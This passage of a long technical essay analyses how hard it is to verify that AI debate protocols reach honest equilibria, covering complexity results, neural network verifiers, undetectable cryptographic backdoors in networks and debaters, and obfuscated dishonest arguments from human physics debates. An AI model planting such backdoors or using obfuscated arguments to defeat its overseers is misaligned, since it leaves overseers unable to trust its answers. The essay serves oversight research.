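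If only one line is wrong, checking lines at random will almost certainly miss it. With just 40 variables, the list has about a trillion lines, so a million random checks have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the faulty one. If the debaters can't find it either, the list is an obfuscated argument and Alice wins with a wrong answer.

One faulty line is enough to refute Alice, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula. If such proofs always existed, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. So even a developer with unlimited time to look for a certificate might find that every valid one is too long to check. This argument is about the hardest formulas, and it doesn't show whether checking trained networks is ever that hard.

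### More players and randomised strategies

Schoenebeck and Vadhan also classify games with more than two players. In the table, a superscript means the algorithm can call a solver for a second class of problems. The class #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many inputs make a circuit output 1. BPP contains problems that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly with a small chance of error, and theorists generally regard these as easy.

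| Game | Check with no tolerance or a minute one | Check with a fixed tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Small payoff tables, one for each player and the few others who affect that player | P | P |
| Two players with many strategies each | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Many players with two strategies each | P^#P-complete | BPP-complete |
| Many players with many strategies each | coNP^#P-complete | coNP^BPP-complete |

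When many players each flip a coin, computing a single expected payoff means averaging over exponentially many outcomes. Schoenebeck and Vadhan use a game in which one player chooses between a sure ½ and the output of a circuit whose inputs are the other players' coin flips. Choosing the circuit is an equilibrium only if it outputs 1 on at least half of all inputs, so an exact check requires counting those inputs. Rubinstein (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games*, notes that computing an exact best response in such games is hard for PP, a class of problems of deciding whether a majority of inputs satisfy a condition. A checker that tolerates a fixed error can instead estimate the average from a sample. This makes the problem easy when each player has only two strategies, but it doesn't make it easier to search many strategies for a better one.

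These results assume that the input lists every move a player might make, with its probability. A trained debater is a network that turns random bits into a message. It might produce any of the 10³⁰¹ messages, and it does not come with a list of their probabilities.

In the proofs of the entries for many players with many strategies, one player searches for a better string while all the others flip coins and receive the same payoff whatever happens. We can merge the coin flippers into a single opponent whose circuit outputs their flips, without changing whether the strategies are in equilibrium. Checking for equilibrium between two players whose strategies are sampling circuits is therefore coNP^#P-complete without a tolerance and coNP^BPP-complete with a fixed one. A better string would still disprove an equilibrium, but confirming the gain now requires counting in the first case and sampling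 in the second.

With a fixed tolerance, a developer can again reduce Alice's strategy to a list by sampling from it. Suppose Alice and Bob send their messages at the same time. The developer draws messages from Alice's network and treats the resulting list as her strategy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, about 1,060 draws are enough to estimate her payoff against one given reply to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. About 140,000 draws make it 99% likely that the list is accurate to within 0.05 against all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ replies at once. The required number of draws grows with the length of the reply, not with the number of possible replies. Sampling therefore makes the randomness manageable, but the developer still has to find the best of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ replies to the list.

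### Best responses over several rounds

Debaters usually respond to each other's messages, so Bob's policy has to specify what he would say after every possible history. This matters much less if Alice's network is deterministic, because Bob can then run a copy of it to find her replies to any messages he chooses, and the messages and replies together determine the judge's verdict. If Bob sends five messages of 1,000 bits each, he is looking for a single 5,000-bit string, and he can test any candidate by running the debate once.

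Finding Bob's best response is therefore an NP search problem, in which he looks for a string that a fast program can recognise as a solution. Checking for equilibrium remains coNP-complete, as in the one-round game. Fixing Alice's policy makes the problem easier, since deciding who wins is a PSPACE problem when neither debater's policy is fixed. If the judge randomises only the final verdict, Bob has no new histories to plan for and can estimate the average verdict by sampling.

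If Alice's network randomises its messages, Bob needs an answer to each message she might send. Suppose a coin sets x, Bob then sets y, and Bob wins if the formula x ≠ y holds. He can always win, but only with a plan that covers both outcomes of the coin. With 1,000-bit messages and ten rounds, a plan written out in full would need an entry for each of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ histories, so there may be no short proof that Bob can do well.

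Christos Papadimitriou studied such contests in 1985 as "games against nature", where one player plans and the other only tosses coins. He showed that deciding whether the planner can win at least half the time is PSPACE-complete. But the planner's best winning probability may be just above or just below one half, so the result leaves open whether a rough estimate would be easier to compute.

The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved a few years later, closes this gap. According to the theorem, interactive proofs can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier, a polynomial-time program that uses random numbers, and tries to convince it of a claim. Some prover can make the verifier accept every time if the claim is true, and no prover can make it accept with a probability above ⅓ if the claim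 is false. In Shamir's protocol, the verifier sends only random numbers and doesn't decide whether to accept until the end.

To turn this into a statement about best responses, treat Alice and the judge together as the verifier:

1. Take any yes-or-no question from a PSPACE problem, and let the claim be that the answer is yes.
2. Alice's policy is to send the verifier's random numbers, one in each round, whatever Bob writes.
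3. Bob plays the prover and sends whatever he likes in reply.
4. The judge applies the verifier's final test to the whole conversation, and Bob wins if the test accepts.

Bob's best response wins with probability 1 if the answer is yes and at most ⅓ if it is no. Estimating that probability to within 0.3 is therefore enough to answer the question, so approximating the payoff of a best response to a randomised opponent is PSPACE-hard.

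Repetition makes the result stronger. If the judge holds ten conversations in a row and requires Bob to pass every test, his chance of winning when the answer is no falls to at most (⅓)¹⁰, or about 0.00002. Suppose Bob can also decline to play at the start and receive exactly (⅓)¹⁰. Declining is a best response if the answer is no, but loses him almost a full point if the answer is yes. With enough repetitions, checking whether Bob is at a best response is PSPACE-hard for any chosen ε below 1.

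The problem is also in PSPACE. A program can go through the tree of possible conversations one branch at a time, averaging over Alice's messages and keeping the best of Bob's. This could take exponential time, but the program only has to store the branch it is on.

The Alice in this proof sends random numbers, which is unlike real debate. The proof shows that no general method for finding best responses can be fast, unless PSPACE is much easier than theorists believe. It doesn't show how hard the problem is for a particular network. The proof also applies only when the number of rounds grows with the size of the question. If the number of rounds is fixed, the approximate problem is in a class called AM, which many theorists expect to equal NP.

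A developer could also remove the randomness by having Alice's network always send its most probable message, both in testing and in use. An ideal Alice would lose nothing, because some deterministic policy is optimal in a game where the players take turns and see everything. The check would then be coNP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete, which is an improvement, but no known algorithm solves coNP-complete problems quickly in general.

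### Checking compared with solving

Checking a proposed solution is often much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. For succinct games, whether checking is easier depends on how accurate the solution has to be.

*On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, studies games in which two players choose strings simultaneously and may randomise. Computing the exact value of such a game is EXP-complete, where EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The paper first proves that computing the value from a payoff table is as hard as any problem in P. The difficulty rises from P to EXP when a circuit describes the table, because the table can be exponentially larger than the circuit. EXP-complete problems provably have no fast algorithm, whereas this is only believed of coNP-complete problems. Exact solving is therefore far harder than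 checking, as far as anyone knows.

Finding the value to within a fixed error is much easier. Fortnow and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for promise-S₂P, a class defined by a kind of debate. Two advocates each submit one short document without seeing the other's, and a polynomial-time judge reads both. The advocate for the correct answer always has a document that wins against anything the other submits. "Promise" means that the problem only includes cases in which the value is clearly above or clearly below the threshold.

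The advocates can settle whether a game's value is clearly above ½ or clearly below it by each submitting a list of strategies, from which the judge computes one average payoff. Fairly short lists are enough because an equal-chance draw from such a list can be an approximately optimal randomised strategy, for the same reason that 140,000 draws were enough to represent Alice's network. If the value is clearly above ½, the player who wants a high payoff has a list that averages more than ½ against every opposing list, and if it is clearly below, the other player has a list that keeps the average under ½ against every opposing list. The hardness proof works in the opposite direction. It turns an arbitrary contest between two documents into a game whose payoff is the verdict, and the value of that game is exactly 1 or 0.

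Finding an approximate solution is not much harder than checking a proposed one. Fortnow and colleagues describe a randomised algorithm that finds approximately optimal strategies in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems, which it uses to find best responses. A developer could use the same solver to check a one-round game. Checking a finished pair of networks is itself coNP-complete, so most of the difficulty remains after training has ended.

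The approximation result covers errors such as 1/1,000, and the work grows as the error shrinks. It does not cover approximation to within a percentage of the value, which would require distinguishing a value of zero from a tiny positive one. Fortnow and colleagues show that approximation to within a percentage can be done with polynomial memory, but that it lies outside promise-S₂P unless much of complexity theory's standard hierarchy of classes collapses.

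There may also be no equilibrium to find if the players cannot randomise. The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires that an efficient pair of models at approximate equilibrium exists. Schoenebeck and Vadhan prove that, for deterministic strategies in one-round games, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is harder than checking whether a given pair is one. The existence problem is complete for Σ₂P, a class of questions of the form "is there an x that works for every y?"

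The proof uses a game in which each player submits a string or passes. If Alice submits x and Bob submits y, Alice receives C(x, y), the output of a circuit C. If exactly one player passes, she receives 1, and if both pass, she receives 0. Bob receives 1 minus her payoff. If some x makes the circuit output 1 for every y, Alice can submit it and neither player can gain by switching. If there is no such x, the player with a payoff of 0 can always gain 1 by switching, so no pair of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium. The problem stays hard for every ε below 1. A developer therefore cannot expect a general-purpose test for whether a set of rules has a deterministic equilibrium, and needs a proof for the particular protocol.

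Prover-verifier games raise another difficulty because they are not zero-sum. Anil and colleagues found an unwanted equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, so a designer would want to know whether the honest equilibrium is the only one. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that deciding whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, even when a table lists every payoff. The proof translates a Boolean formula into a game that always has an equilibrium in which both players choose a default move and receive 0. Other equilibria, worth 1 to each player, exist exactly when the formula is satisfiable. It is also NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which a player never makes a given move, such as sending an honest proof.

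### Asking for less than a best response

Since a tolerance just below 1 doesn't make checking easier, one might try a different relaxation. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) requires only that no player choose an action that does strictly worse than every alternative. It studies circuit games with many players, each with a fixed number of actions.

Deciding whether any combination of actions meets even this weak requirement is NP-complete, and counting the combinations that do is #P-complete. The proof replaces each variable of a circuit with a group of k players, where k is the number of actions each player has. Unless the players' actions encode an input that satisfies the circuit, the payoffs within each group are 0, 1, ..., k − 1 in some order, so someone in the group always gets 0 and would do better with any other action. A satisfying input gives everyone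 a high payoff, so no one is playing a worst response.

A combination of strategies in which no player uses a worst response can be hard to find, even in games that always have one. In potential games, a single function tracks every player's gain from switching strategies, so players who keep improving eventually reach an equilibrium. Ahunbay and colleagues prove that finding a combination without worst responses in these games is complete for PLS, the class of problems whose goal is to find a solution that no small change can improve. Finding an exact equilibrium in deterministic strategies is equally hard.

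If each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours and each player has enough actions, there is always a combination of actions in which no player's action is a worst response, and a randomised algorithm can find one quickly. But deciding whether these games have a deterministic equilibrium is still NP-complete when each player has 28 or more actions.

The problem also becomes easier if only some players have to meet the requirement. Suppose that a fraction α of the players must each choose an action from the best fraction β of their options. Trying random combinations quickly finds a solution if α is at most β, but the problem is NP-hard if α is larger. With ten actions each, this method quickly finds a combination in which 90% of the players avoid their worst response, but it can be relied on to give only 10% of them a best response.

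These results have little bearing on a debate between two networks. They concern finding a combination of actions, and with a fixed number of actions per player, anyone can check a given combination quickly. A debate is the opposite case, with two players and an enormous number of messages. If each player picks one of 10³⁰¹ messages at random, the chance that either has picked the single worst response is at most 2 in 10³⁰¹. Avoiding the worst response is therefore trivial and would guarantee nothing about honesty.

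Rubinstein studies a relaxation closer to the one a developer needs, in which each action a player uses must come within ε of a best response. He proves that, for some fixed ε, finding such an ε-equilibrium in succinct games with many players is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. His proof gives an ε of 10⁻⁸, with 10,000 actions per player. A developer would accept a far larger error, so this result too leaves the practical case open.

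### Certifying an answer decides the question

In the satisfiability game, as in every successful oversight protocol, proving that Alice's shortfall on a question is small enough also proves that her answer is right. Suppose a wrong answer to some question lowers Alice's payoff by at least Δ against Bob's best response. If an auditor proves that her shortfall on that question is less than Δ, her answer must be right. Any method that could always produce such proofs for correct answers could therefore recognise correct answers without a debate.

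This is circular, because the developer set up the debate for questions that the judge could not answer alone. In the game about the formula with 300 variables, the judge can check one assignment but cannot rule out all 10⁹⁰. To certify that no Bob can beat the answer "unsatisfiable", an auditor must rule out all of them.

Such an audit gets harder as the protocol becomes able to decide harder problems. Irving and colleagues proved that optimal debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) shows that debates can still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE when the judge reads only a constant number of bits, however long the debate is, and uses a small number of random bits to choose which ones. But certifying that one side wins against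 every opponent still means deciding the original PSPACE problem, and reducing what the judge reads doesn't make that easier.

Auditing is somewhat easier with Alice's finished network than with only the question. If the network is deterministic, the audit is a coNP problem, because only Bob's messages remain unknown. There is still no known polynomial-time algorithm for it.

The auditor could delegate the search to another AI system. If that system finds a reply that beats Alice, the auditor can run the debate to confirm it. If it finds nothing, the auditor has to know how close it came to a best response. A second debate about whether Alice has a weakness would need its own evidence that the debaters play close to optimally.

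The argument does not rule out every certificate. If Alice counted primes with a program that mathematicians had proved correct, that one proof would cover all her answers. But her answers could then be trusted without any debate, and a trained network comes with no such proof. A protocol might also include a fixed opponent and a proof that this opponent defeats every wrong claim, so the auditor would not need to consider all possible opponents. This option is not available for every question, because the opponent must be able to find the flaw in a wrong claim with feasible computation.

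The circularity is also weaker for averages. A proof that Alice's exploitability is low gives the developer a limit on her overall share of wrong answers without an answer key, though it doesn't show whether any particular answer is right. How hard such a proof is to find depends on the questions she usually gets and on the weaknesses that training tends to leave in a network. The completeness results cannot show how hard it is in practice, because a problem can be coNP-complete even if almost all of its typical cases are easy.

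## Whether worst-case hardness applies to trained networks

The hardness theorems are about worst cases. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm gives the right verdict for every game and every pair of policies, but a developer has only one pair to check. Satisfiability, for example, is NP-complete, yet programs called SAT solvers routinely solve formulas from computer chip verification that have hundreds of thousands of variables. The same programs fail on some other formulas with only a few hundred variables. The chip formulas have a structure that solvers can use, and nobody designed them to be hard.

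A trained network might be an easy case too. Gradient descent makes many small adjustments that raise the reward, and nothing in that process obviously favours weights that encode a difficult puzzle. If so, a competent search might find any serious weakness in Alice's policy, or a competent solver might prove that there is none.

A method can be good at finding weaknesses but unable to prove that none exist, and an upper bound on exploitability requires that proof. SAT solvers can find a satisfying assignment and can also prove that a formula has none.

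### What neural network verifiers can prove

A neural network verifier takes a network and a set of inputs and tries to prove that the output stays within some limit for every input in the set. A complete verifier, given enough time, either finds the proof or produces an input that breaks the limit. Checking a deterministic Alice is a problem of this kind. The network is Alice's joined to the judge's, the inputs are Bob's possible messages, and the verifier checks whether any of them makes the judge rule for Bob.

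Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier proved the problem NP-complete by translating formulas into networks, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts. Verification remains hard even when the network's shape is heavily restricted. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks four neurons wide whose only input is a number between 0 and 1. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even approximating a network's maximum output to within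 any constant factor is NP-hard.

These proofs use carefully chosen weights, so a little randomness in the weights might make the hard cases easy. Soltanalian (2026) examined this possibility in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. In the paper's setup, an adversary picks a network, random noise slightly changes every weight, and the verifier's running time is averaged over the noise. Soltanalian proved that no verifier that is always right runs in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The result holds for noise of about 0.0005 on weights between −1 and 1.

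The proof translates a formula with m clauses into a network whose largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. It starts from formulas in which either all clauses can be true together or at most 90% can, and telling these cases apart is NP-hard. With 300 clauses, the largest output is 100 in the first case and at most 90 in the second. The noise almost never moves the output by as much as 5, so determining whether the output can exceed 95 still distinguishes the two cases. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The adversary still chooses the starting network, and gradient descent might never produce one like it.

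Complete verifiers take the range of each input and compute a range for every neuron, layer by layer, until they have limits on the output. If the limits are too loose, they split the problem into cases, such as "this neuron is on" and "this neuron is off", and repeat the calculation for each. The number of cases can double with every split, so the worst-case time is exponential.

An annual competition gives some idea of what verification tools can handle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the next edition ranked 13 tools. Its networks included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for which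 the tools had to decide whether changes to selected pixels, from one to all of them, could alter the classification. A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't show that any tool solved the problem, since a tool may run out of time.

The competition's transformers were far smaller than today's language models, which belong to the same family. They had two or three layers and three attention heads because the proposers considered full-sized ones too difficult. Tools had 100 seconds to decide whether changing each colour value in a small image by at most 1/255 could change the label.

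A language-model debater is hard to verify partly because it has billions of parameters, and partly because its possible messages differ so much from one another. This variety is a bigger obstacle than the number of messages. One transformer verification problem covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, since each of 3,072 colour values can go up, go down or stay the same. That is far more than Bob's 10³⁰¹ messages, but verifiers can handle these images because they are nearly identical, which keeps the ranges narrow. A range wide enough to include every argument Bob could make would probably give no useful limit on the verdict, and the verifier would have to split it into an enormous number of cases.

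Rounding errors create a further problem because many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a limit only within a small tolerance, so a proof of safety and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample whose output missed the requirement by at most 0.0001 still earned full points but did not count against another tool's proof of safety. The organisers acknowledge that verdicts very close to a limit can still depend on how a particular machine rounds.

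### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Some networks contain a deliberately hidden weakness called a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key change the network's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could then sell applicants a service that changes a few digits in their applications so that the classifier approves them.

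One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a routine that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the routine chooses the output. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. A tester who can query both the original and the altered classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. Reading the weights doesn't make such an input easier to find, although the tester might notice the routine.

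A stronger construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who sees the weights, the architecture, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This works for networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and never trained. The company draws those weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, and adding the key to an input reverses the classification. Telling the tampered numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one type of network, the problem involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for ReLU networks it amounts to finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

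This limits what anyone can certify about a network of unknown origin. Suppose honest training always produced robust classifiers, meaning that no slight change to an input can reverse their output. An efficient test that approved all robust classifiers and rejected all others would then distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. An efficient test that almost never approves a non-robust network must therefore reject almost every honest network too.

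The same trick would work in a debate. A supplier could deliver an Alice who concedes whenever Bob's message contains a valid signature. Bob's best response would then win every debate, so her exploitability would be as high as the game's value allows. But no opponent the developer could feasibly train would find that response, so her measured exploitability might be close to zero. Her answers could still all be correct. A backdoor triggered by signed questions would be worse, because someone with the key could get wrong answers at will, while tests on ordinary questions would show nothing unusual.

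Goldwasser and colleagues call their stronger construction a proof of concept. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the construction covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, which excludes pre-trained models. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that an attacker without the key to the lattice version can efficiently find even stronger alterations than the backdoor provides. Even the honest networks were therefore not robust, and a tester would be right to reject them.

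Later constructions extend to language models but have other drawbacks. One of them can hide a backdoor in any network, but it needs a form of program obfuscation that remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another, which builds cryptographic routines into a language model's weights. No efficient search can trigger this backdoor, even with access to the weights, but a tester might still detect that it is there.

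### Whether ordinary training hides weaknesses

A developer who trains both debaters and generates the random numbers does not have to worry about a dishonest supplier. Training itself could still produce weaknesses that are infeasible to find.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a more modest task. A defender sees a network and one input and must decide whether that input is a trigger. If an efficient algorithm can learn the network's class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists. The defender relearns the function several times from random examples and rejects the input if the network's output on it differs from that of most relearned versions. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

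Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, since networks are hard to reverse-engineer. They also note that a developer has the full record of training, which might be enough to expose a trigger. In their construction, the original secret key would reveal the trigger immediately.

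*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that training creates cryptographic backdoors. It considers attackers who influence a network only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover the trigger rule by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore cannot be installed this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender succeeded together when the secret behind the trigger rule was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it was the key to a hard cryptographic problem.

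However, Kaneko's defender needs examples of triggers, and an auditor looking for a first weakness has none. A network could easily learn to concede whenever Bob's message contains a particular 20-letter password. Someone who could only query the network would have about 2 × 10²⁸ passwords to try. Training is unlikely to teach a password by accident, but it might leave the network conceding to some rare string.

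Bogdanov and colleagues show that honest training can leave weaknesses that are infeasible to find. They study networks whose first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights. Such a network contains collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find any of them. A dishonest trainer can plant a collision and remember it, but the resulting network is statistically almost the same as an honestly trained one. In small tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the outputs of planted pairs differed by a few ten-billionths, while three search methods found no pair whose outputs differed by less than 0.03.

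This is direct evidence against treating a failed search as proof, because these networks have the property that the searches fail to find. It doesn't establish the same for debaters, because the theorem requires that the first layer stays frozen and that the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, whereas developers of language models usually train every layer. A collision also isn't necessarily a wrong answer.

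### Learning which cases occur

Lechner and colleagues argue that computational power is probably not the main advantage of advanced AI systems. As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer could efficiently simulate any physical machine, so even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. When a system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

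The argument applies to both Alice and Bob. Alice may answer the kinds of questions she has practised well, even if she can't solve every possible one. Bob may learn where her arguments tend to go wrong and find the one faulty line in a long list without reading most of it. If the formulas in the satisfiability game came from chip designs, for instance, he might learn which assignments are worth trying. He would then be much more likely to catch a wrong answer than the worst-case theorems suggest.

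But Alice and Bob do not benefit equally. Exploitability averages over questions, so Alice only has to do well on typical ones, but it assumes the best possible reply to each question, which Bob's search has to find however unusual it is. Training also removes the weaknesses that Bob finds, so the remaining ones are those his methods miss. A new opponent trained in the same way may miss them too, though a different approach can find them, as attackers showed when they beat superhuman Go programs.

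Learning the distribution of cases makes it easier to refute a claim of low exploitability, but a learned search that fails to find an exploit doesn't prove the claim. It therefore doesn't give a developer the upper bound on exploitability they need.

### Checkers for particular policies

Under standard assumptions, the theorems rule out an efficient checker that is right about every policy, but not one that is right about a single policy or a restricted family. For any single trained network, some very short program prints a correct upper bound on its exploitability, but it is hard to know which program that is.

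Christiano and colleagues describe a checker that uses the structure of one restricted family, decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and ends at a leaf that holds the output. If an attacker changes the output on very few inputs, those inputs must end at unusually deep leaves, which random inputs rarely reach. The defender follows the suspect input to its leaf and rejects it if the leaf is too deep, without running the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues say that such examples are scarce. This check cannot be applied directly to a large neural network, which has no leaves.

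A checker that can answer "don't know" would still be useful if it never approved a bad policy and approved at least some good ones. The developer could then train Alice to be a policy that the checker approves. One of the two transformers in the 2026 competition was trained this way, with a small extra penalty that favours weights for which range calculations give tight limits. Both transformers label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, probably partly because the proposers made them so small. A debater would have to become easy to check without losing so much ability.

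## Exploitability against opponents with limited computation

Without such a checker, a developer can still ask how much Alice would lose to the opponents that a given amount of computation can produce. This quantity is easier to estimate than exploitability, but a low value can mean either that Alice is honest or that her opponents cannot find her lies.

### A budget for the opponent

Let T be the opponent's budget, for example a number of arithmetic operations. Two definitions follow the earlier ones:

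floor_T(A) = the minimum of u(A, B′) over all policies B′ that Bob can find and run within T

bounded exploitability of A at T = v − floor_T(A)

Raising T never takes an option away from Bob, because he doesn't have to use all the computation he is allowed. So as T grows, the floor never rises and bounded exploitability never falls. Bounded exploitability never exceeds ordinary exploitability, which puts no limit on Bob's computation. At very small T it can be negative, because Alice can earn more than the game value against a weak enough opponent.

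A chess program that always resigns has the same high exploitability at every limit T on the opponent's computation, while a strong program with one obscure losing line has low exploitability until T is large enough for the opponent to find that line.

The limit on Bob's computation has to cover finding a policy as well as running it. Suppose Alice's argument has a million steps and only step 437,912 is false. A policy that always objects to step 437,912 takes almost no computation to run, but Bob may need hundreds of thousands of checks to find it. If he searches at random, the search counts as part of his policy, and finding the false step counts only in proportion to its probability.

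### Which alternative policies count

Whether two policies are in equilibrium depends on the alternatives we compare them with. For example, suppose two networks play rock-paper-scissors against each other, and each plays rock almost always and paper once in a billion games. A small change to one network's weights might double its chance of playing paper, which would raise its average score by half a billionth of a point. That gain is smaller than any tolerance a developer would set, so the pair passes as an approximate local equilibrium, even though either network could gain about half a point per game by always playing paper.

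Whether training finds the switch to paper depends on the method. If the method only reinforces moves that the network happens to try, the network has a 0.1% chance of trying paper at least once in a million games. A method that forces the network to try every move finds the improvement immediately.

The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues makes claims about three different sets of alternatives.

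| Alternatives to the present policy | Claims that depend on them |
|---|---|
| Policies with slightly different weights | Training has settled at a local equilibrium |
| Policies that training can find within T | Training can reach the equilibrium in realistic time; the networks have not left well-rewarded strategies unexplored; retraining during deployment keeps errors rare |
| All policies that the game permits | The local equilibrium is also an approximate global one; approximate global equilibria produce few wrong answers |

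One of their claims combines two of these sets. It requires an efficient pair of models to exist at global equilibrium, so the pair must run on limited computation but withstand every policy the game permits.

When a developer freezes Alice and trains Bob against her, they test her only against the policies in the middle row. The theorem that links equilibrium to correct answers usually requires considering the policies in the bottom row. Obfuscated arguments show how badly that link can fail when Bob is limited to the middle row.

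### Physics debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (*Writeup*, 2020) ran debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 with people in place of AI systems. They chose short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Of two debaters who understood the physics, one defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a clearly worse one by any means. A judge who lacked their knowledge of physics had ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

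Free-form debate fell short of this, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from weak points. The researchers therefore added structure. In each round, each debater supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last, narrow dispute.

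The dishonest debater then used ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, he argued that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes, so its displacement increases and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement may not. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't increase. He could pick whichever meaning suited the claim under attack.

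The remedy was cross-examination, in which the organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about how the debate continued, and the copy has to choose one meaning of "the iceberg". If it always gives the same answer, the opponent can attack whichever claim that meaning makes false, and if its answers vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so in one version for human debaters, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may go back to the original statement and change his later moves.

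### A flaw that neither debater can locate

Even with cross-examination, an honest debater could still fail to find the mistake in a dishonest argument. Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes. She knew that without energy losses the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she argued that it squirts further from one pipe, using the Bernoulli principle that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure. When she switched to the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

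By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, believed that they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They also gave a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim C, choose a statement S that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. Then assert two things:

1. If S is true, C is true.
2. If statement 1 is true, C is true.

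Together these imply C. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. C is false, so exactly one of the two statements is false: statement 1 if S is true, and statement 2 if S is false. Neither debater knows which, because neither knows whether S is true. The dishonest debater can defend either statement in the same way, with a new S. A false statement splits into one true and one false statement, and a true statement splits into two true ones. After 20 rounds, the full argument has 2²⁰ (about a million) steps, exactly one of which is false.

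The dishonest debater looks for a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He doesn't have to know where the flaw ends up.

Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes their meaning, but not one who makes an obfuscated argument, because that debater means the same thing throughout and can answer every question consistently. A saved copy of the debater doesn't know where the flaw is, so no question can bring it out. In theory, cross-examination extends what optimal debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose yes answers may need exponentially long proofs. But that result assumes debaters have unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, the class in which every yes answer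 has a short proof that a fast randomized checker can verify.

The evidence consists of worked examples, with no measured error rates. Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for three physics problems but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They were less sure the tactic would help a dishonest debater in free-form debates, where many other tricks are available. Researchers already knew that hard computations could defeat debate in theory. The new observation was that people could often produce such cases in everyday language, without cryptography.

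### A million steps and a thousand checks

Suppose there are about 1,000,000 steps and Bob can check 1,000 of them. He wins if he names the false step, which the judge then checks correctly, and loses otherwise. An ideal Alice would have given the right answer and won, so the game's value is 1.

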